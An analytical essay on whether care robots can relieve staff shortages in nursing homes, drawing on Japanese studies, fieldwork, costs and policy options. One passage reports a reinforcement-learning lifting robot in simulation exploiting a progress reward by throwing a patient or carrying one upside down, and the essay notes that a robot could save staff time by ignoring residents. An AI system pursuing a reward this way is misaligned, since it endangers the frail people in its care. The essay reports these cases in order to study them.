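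The first part of this argument leaves out a good deal. Robots need charging, cleaning and repairs, and somebody has to pay for them.

Ethical rules can save staff time only where staff watch a robot because it might make a bad decision about a person. Staff watch a lifting robot mainly because it might drop somebody, and a rule about refusals would not prevent that. A bed sensor that reports when a resident gets up needs hardly any watching, with or without ethical rules. The rules could save the most time on tasks between these two, such as reminding people to take medicine, walking them to therapy and fetching things.

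### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has used care robots more widely than most countries, so its nursing homes provide the best evidence of how they affect staffing. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2017 survey of 857 homes. According to Stanford University (2026), the study was published in *Health Affairs Review* in August.

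About a quarter of the homes had at least one robot, though few looked like robots. The most common kind, in 14.9% of homes, monitored residents and alerted staff when one fell or got out of bed. Another 7.7% had lifting aids, some of which the carer wears. Only 2.8% had robots for communication.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because the homes that bought robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager. The economists therefore used differences in government subsidies as an instrumental variable. Each prefecture planned how many robots it would subsidise, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and some planned far more per home than others. If these plans were otherwise unrelated to staffing, then extra staff in the generous prefectures must be due to the robots.

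| Outcome | Estimated effect of having a robot |
|---|---|
| Care workers | 28% more |
| Nurses | 39% more |
| Permanent staff | No clear change |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | About twice as many |
| Managers who call staff retention a problem | Fewer |
| Staff turnover | No clear change |
| Revenue growth | No clear change |

The homes with robots employed more carers per resident. This is reassuring for carers who fear losing their jobs, but it counts against the hope that robots will reduce the number of carers a country needs.

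Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not record hours, so a home may have replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers. The extra staff may also have come from other homes, which would not increase the number of carers nationally. Robots add to the national workforce only if they keep people in care work who would otherwise have left, or bring in people who could not have taken the job before. Both are plausible, especially for part-timers.

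The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8% more staff. The economists suggest that this figure is too low because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. Even so, it is hard to see why a few sensors or lifting aids would lead an average home, with 42 care workers, to hire twelve more.

A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by three of the same economists (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston), gives more modest numbers, based on surveys of homes in 2020 and 2022. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with 3% more carers, or about 1.2 people, and with staff leaving less often.

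Residents seem to have benefited too. Homes with more robots used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores, and their staff spent more of their effort on what the economists call "human touch" tasks. But robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. All these results are correlations, and a home that buys sensors may already be trying to use restraints less.

### Robots that need looking after

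The anthropologist James Wright saw much less benefit when he did fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home that was trying out three robots. In his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes how each of them made work:

- Staff soon gave up on Hug, a lifting machine, because wheeling it from room to room took too long.
- Paro, the robot seal, was more popular, but staff had to keep an eye on it. One resident kept trying to pull off its fur, and another would not eat or go to bed without it.
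- Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise classes. A care worker had to stand next to it and do the exercises as well, so that the residents would join in.

Staff also had to move the robots, clean them, start them, explain them to residents and put them away. Reviews cited by Eggleston and colleagues describe similar extra work, including repairs and helping residents use the machines. One of these reviews, from 2024, concluded that robots had not yet reduced nursing staff's workload as hoped.

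Managers and carers may also see the same robots differently. In the economists' survey of more than 700 managers in 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a Japanese government survey of workers who had used such robots, only 42% said the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often. The two surveys asked different questions, but workers are probably the better judges of their own stress.

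Wright and the economists could both be right. Most of the robots in the economists' studies were monitoring systems that can save a carer a walk down the corridor. Wright watched larger or more sociable machines that somebody had to operate, which are closer to the robots people write ethical rules for.

### What the machines can do now

Lifting is the hardest work to automate and among the most tiring to do by hand. Carers in Japan lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to APPSO. In *Into My Arms* (November 2026), Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported what they believe is the first time a humanoid robot has moved a medical dummy from bed to wheelchair with no human help during the movement. The robot, AIREC, has two arms, a wheeled base and 35 independent directions of movement.

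AIREC learned the task in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and repeats those that earn a reward. When the researchers mainly rewarded it for getting the patient closer to the wheelchair, the simulated robot often threw the patient, and in one run it carried the patient upside down by the ankles. They fixed this with three changes:

1. They rewarded the robot for bringing its arms and body close to chosen points on the patient, such as the shoulders and thighs.
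2. They rewarded progress towards the wheelchair only while the robot held the patient close.
3. They suggested a rough path for the patient's body, which the robot could later abandon for a better one.

With these changes, it learned to do the transfer well in about an hour on a single graphics card. In simulation, it could also handle bodies of different heights and weights, and when the researchers trained it with random pushes to the patient's chest, it learned to hold the patient more tightly.

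In the demonstration on the real robot, AIREC replayed movements from the simulation without adjusting them to what was happening. The same movements sometimes worked and sometimes failed with a 15-kilogram dummy, which weighed about as much as a small child. The robot can carry at most about 35 kilograms, so it could not lift most adults.

Miller and colleagues calculate that each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton metres of turning force to hold a 50-kilogram person half a metre away. AIREC's motors are rated at 220. The calculation seems to put the person's whole weight on each arm, but even if the two arms shared the weight, each motor would need about 245.

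Stronger motors already exist. Safety is a harder problem, because nobody can yet guarantee that the trained software will not do something dangerous when the patient is lying in a slightly different position. The researchers also think the robot needs a sense of touch over its whole body. AIREC's reward does not depend on whether the patient wants to get up, so a care home would have to add a separate rule for that.

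Several Japanese humanoid robots lifted real people between 2006 and 2015, including RIBA, the predecessor of Robear, but a carer had to help, for example by lifting the patient's legs. AIREC improves on them by doing the whole movement alone, which matters for saving labour, but so far it has lifted only a light dummy that does not struggle.

AIREC's project leader expects it to reach hospitals and care homes around 2030, according to Wang. The team's next target, also for 2030, is changing nappies. Alexander König, a robotics professor at the Technical University of Munich, does not expect the big breakthrough for humanoid robots before 2036, he says in ntv's August interview *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026). AI software has often improved faster than experts expected, but better software alone would not strengthen AIREC's shoulders or show that it is safe to use with frail people.

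### Robots already at work

The robots in use today mostly do easier tasks. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a Shenzhen nursing home where robots recite poems, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess. One wheeled humanoid delivers things to residents' rooms, folds clothes and tidies tables. The home's vice president praises the robots, but the article gives no figures for staff time.

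Wang reports that a centre in Beijing brought in more than 40 kinds of robot and dropped over ten of them within five months. One lifelike machine that could exchange lines of poetry with residents cost 700,000 to 800,000 yuan and lasted a week. The makers of another Chinese robot cut its price from about 300,000 yuan to under 20,000 by concentrating on a few jobs, such as night rounds and medication reminders, and nearly 300 institutions now use it.

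In South Korea, local governments have given thousands of talking dolls called Hyodol to older people who live alone. The doll chats, reminds its owner to take medicine, and can alert a care worker if it detects no movement for a long time. Euronews' *Cuando el cuidador es un robot* (2026) describes two social robots in Germany, Emma and Willi, that talk with older people and remind them about medicine. German engineers are also developing a robot to carry supplies on hospital wards and interact with patients, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026).

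Prices vary enormously. Wang gives these examples:

| Robot | Cost |
|---|---|
| Companion robots in China | Mostly 20,000 to 50,000 yuan |
| Advanced care robots in China | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Some patrol robots in China | Nearly 80,000 yuan a year to rent |
| PALRO, a Japanese companion robot | About $5,500 to buy or $250 a month to rent |
| AIREC, when it first goes on sale | At least 10 million yen |

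The average Japanese care worker earned 303,000 yen a month in 2024, including bonuses, according to ARC WATCHING's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025). AIREC would therefore cost about 33 months of one carer's pay, before repairs. If it lasted five years, it would have to do more than half of a full-time carer's work to pay for itself. A machine that works day and night might manage that, but Japanese care homes have an average margin of only about 2.4%, so few could afford to try one without a subsidy.

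### A sum for one night shift

How much labour a robot saves depends heavily on how closely somebody has to watch it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot does rounds, gives reminders and fetches things on an eight-hour night shift. This work would take a carer 120 minutes, and it takes the robot 180. Staff spend an average of 25 minutes per shift charging, cleaning and repairing the robot.

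| Staff minutes per shift | Somebody watches the robot constantly | The robot calls when it needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Work the robot takes over | +120 | +120 |
| Charging, cleaning and repairs | −25 | −25 |
| Watching the robot | −180 | 0 |
| Answering eight calls of five minutes each | 0 | −40 |
| **Net saving** | **−85** | **+55** |

If staff have to watch the robot constantly, the home would do better not to use it. Without constant watching, the robot saves 55 minutes, or about 11% of one carer's shift. Even if every carer in Japan had such a robot on every shift, the saving would be only about half of the 22% needed to close the gap in 2040.

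The time saved also depends on how often the robot calls staff, and at 19 calls a night it falls to zero. Many sensible ethical rules require the robot to fetch a person whenever an answer is unclear or a refusal might be dangerous, so a cautious set of rules could use up all the time the robot saves. The home could relax the rules to reduce calls, but residents would then be somewhat less safe or have their wishes followed less often.

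Constant watching is less of a problem for work that normally takes two people. If two carers spend five minutes each lifting someone, they use ten minutes of staff time. A robot that takes eight minutes with one carer watching would save two minutes of staff time and spare both carers' backs, whether or not it follows ethical rules.

No study has shown that a deployed care robot with explicit ethical rules saves labour. The robots in the Japanese studies were mainly sensors and physical aids, and neither study examined whether any of them used ethical rules. The robots that do have these rules, such as the Andersons' Nao and the rehabilitation robot with nine SLEEC rules, are prototypes that researchers have tested in simulations and demonstrations.

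In a fair test, researchers would give the same robot to two groups of care homes. Staff in one group would supervise it as they do now, while in the other it would follow its ethical rules and call for help when the rules required it. Researchers would count every minute that staff spent on the robot, including repairs and false alarms. They would also need to count falls, missed medicines and refusals that the robot overrode, since a robot could easily save time by ignoring residents.

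### Would better pay do more?

Some economists doubt there is a shortage of people who could do care work. Maciej Lis, writing for the OECD, finds that too few workers seem ready to take these jobs "at the current working conditions". On this view, the obvious remedy is to improve those conditions.

Care workers in Japan earn 83,000 yen a month less than the average for all industries, according to ARC WATCHING, and the gap has been growing. The government arranged a rise of about 6,000 yen a month in early 2024, then funded increases of 2.5% and 2%. Closing the gap for the equivalent of 1.63 million full-time workers would cost very roughly 1.6 trillion yen a year. Japan's subsidies for care robots and related technology came to 12.2 billion yen in the 2023 financial year, less than a hundredth of that. Robots may appeal to governments partly because subsidising them is much cheaper than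 raising care workers' pay.

Japan has previously met rising care needs by hiring more workers. Between 2000 and 2022, the number of people officially recognised as needing care rose from 2.4 million to 7 million, while the number of care workers roughly quadrupled, from about 550,000 to 2.15 million. The comparison of worker numbers is approximate because the ministry changed how it counts them. Almost none of this growth can have depended on robots.

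Robots could improve working conditions. In one Japanese survey, 14.3% of people who had left care work gave lower back pain as a reason, and a good lifting aid might have kept some of them in the job. But it would not have helped people who left for other reasons, and robots could also lower pay. An earlier version of the nursing-home study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that robots reduced the monthly wages of permanently employed nurses. The economists interpret this as a sign of a lighter workload, which is possible, but a nurse who needs the income may not see the change as an improvement.

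Migrants already fill many of the gaps in Europe's care workforce. Across 26 European countries, the OECD found that the foreign-born share of care workers rose from 14% in 2014 to 21% in 2024. In Sweden, Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg it is about 40%. In 2019 Japan created a visa route open to care workers, but many of the foreign nurses who passed its national exam between 2008 and 2019 later left, partly because of the language and the working conditions.

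Migration cannot solve the problem for the whole world. According to the Decade of Healthy Ageing, a WHO-led programme, 80% of older people will live in low- and middle-income countries by 2050. These countries will need their own carers, and a nurse who moves from Manila to Osaka leaves patients behind. Higher pay has a similar limit, because some of the extra carers would come from hospitals and nurseries that are also short of staff. Reducing the need for care would avoid both problems. The OECD recommends promoting healthier ageing and providing more care in the community, and notes that in many countries fewer than 1% of people aged 65 or over use adult day care.

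Countries can combine these remedies. Japan's health ministry lists five, including higher pay, training and foreign workers, and puts robots under the one about keeping staff and raising productivity. That supporting role seems about right for robots over the next ten years. Higher pay can attract carers this year who can lift an adult and recognise when someone is frightened, while the robots that might do the heaviest work are still being tested on dummies. Robots could matter much more in the 2040s, when there may be far fewer young people to hire at any wage.

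### Who would get a robot, and who would get a person?

At first, robots would probably go to people who already receive good care. In the Japanese studies, large, well-managed care homes were the most likely to adopt them. Villages may need them more. ARC WATCHING reports that home-care visits have fallen in Japan's mountain and island areas, as well as in its cities, mainly because there are too few staff. A robot that calls for help after a fall could be very useful to someone whose nearest carer is an hour away, but an engineer would have to travel just as far to repair it.

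If robots become cheap, human carers could become a luxury. The OECD estimates that older people's out-of-pocket care costs already average 70% of their median income, and that almost half of those who need care are at risk of poverty even with public support. Wealthier families could pay for a person to bathe an older relative and talk to them, while poorer families might have to accept a robot and the loss of human contact that worries many critics. The headline of König's interview with ntv suggests an even starker future choice, between a robot and no care at all.

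That comparison is a good reason to let poor people have robots, since a reminder from a machine is better than a missed dose. But it is a bad basis for public policy, because governments help decide whether the alternative is no care at all. Talking to a resident for ten minutes produces no figure for a budget, and APPSO points out that once machines do all the tasks a manager can measure, human carers become difficult to defend in a budget meeting.

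Many Japanese nursing homes could cut staff after buying robots without breaking the law. Japan requires at least one carer or nurse for every three residents. The ordinary nursing homes in Eggleston's study had one for every 1.2 residents on average, although that figure counts each part-timer as a full worker.

Public insurance could make access to robots fairer. China has expanded its trials of long-term care insurance from 49 cities to 70, and Wang reports that in places such as Binzhou the insurance now helps people rent care equipment, in some cases for about 17 yuan a month. Access to human carers also needs protection. A government that subsidises robots could require each care home to keep staff hours per resident at their previous level for a few years, and to offer a human carer to anyone who does not want a robot to wash them. These conditions would reduce the savings, so a government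 that mainly wants to spend less on care would probably not impose them.
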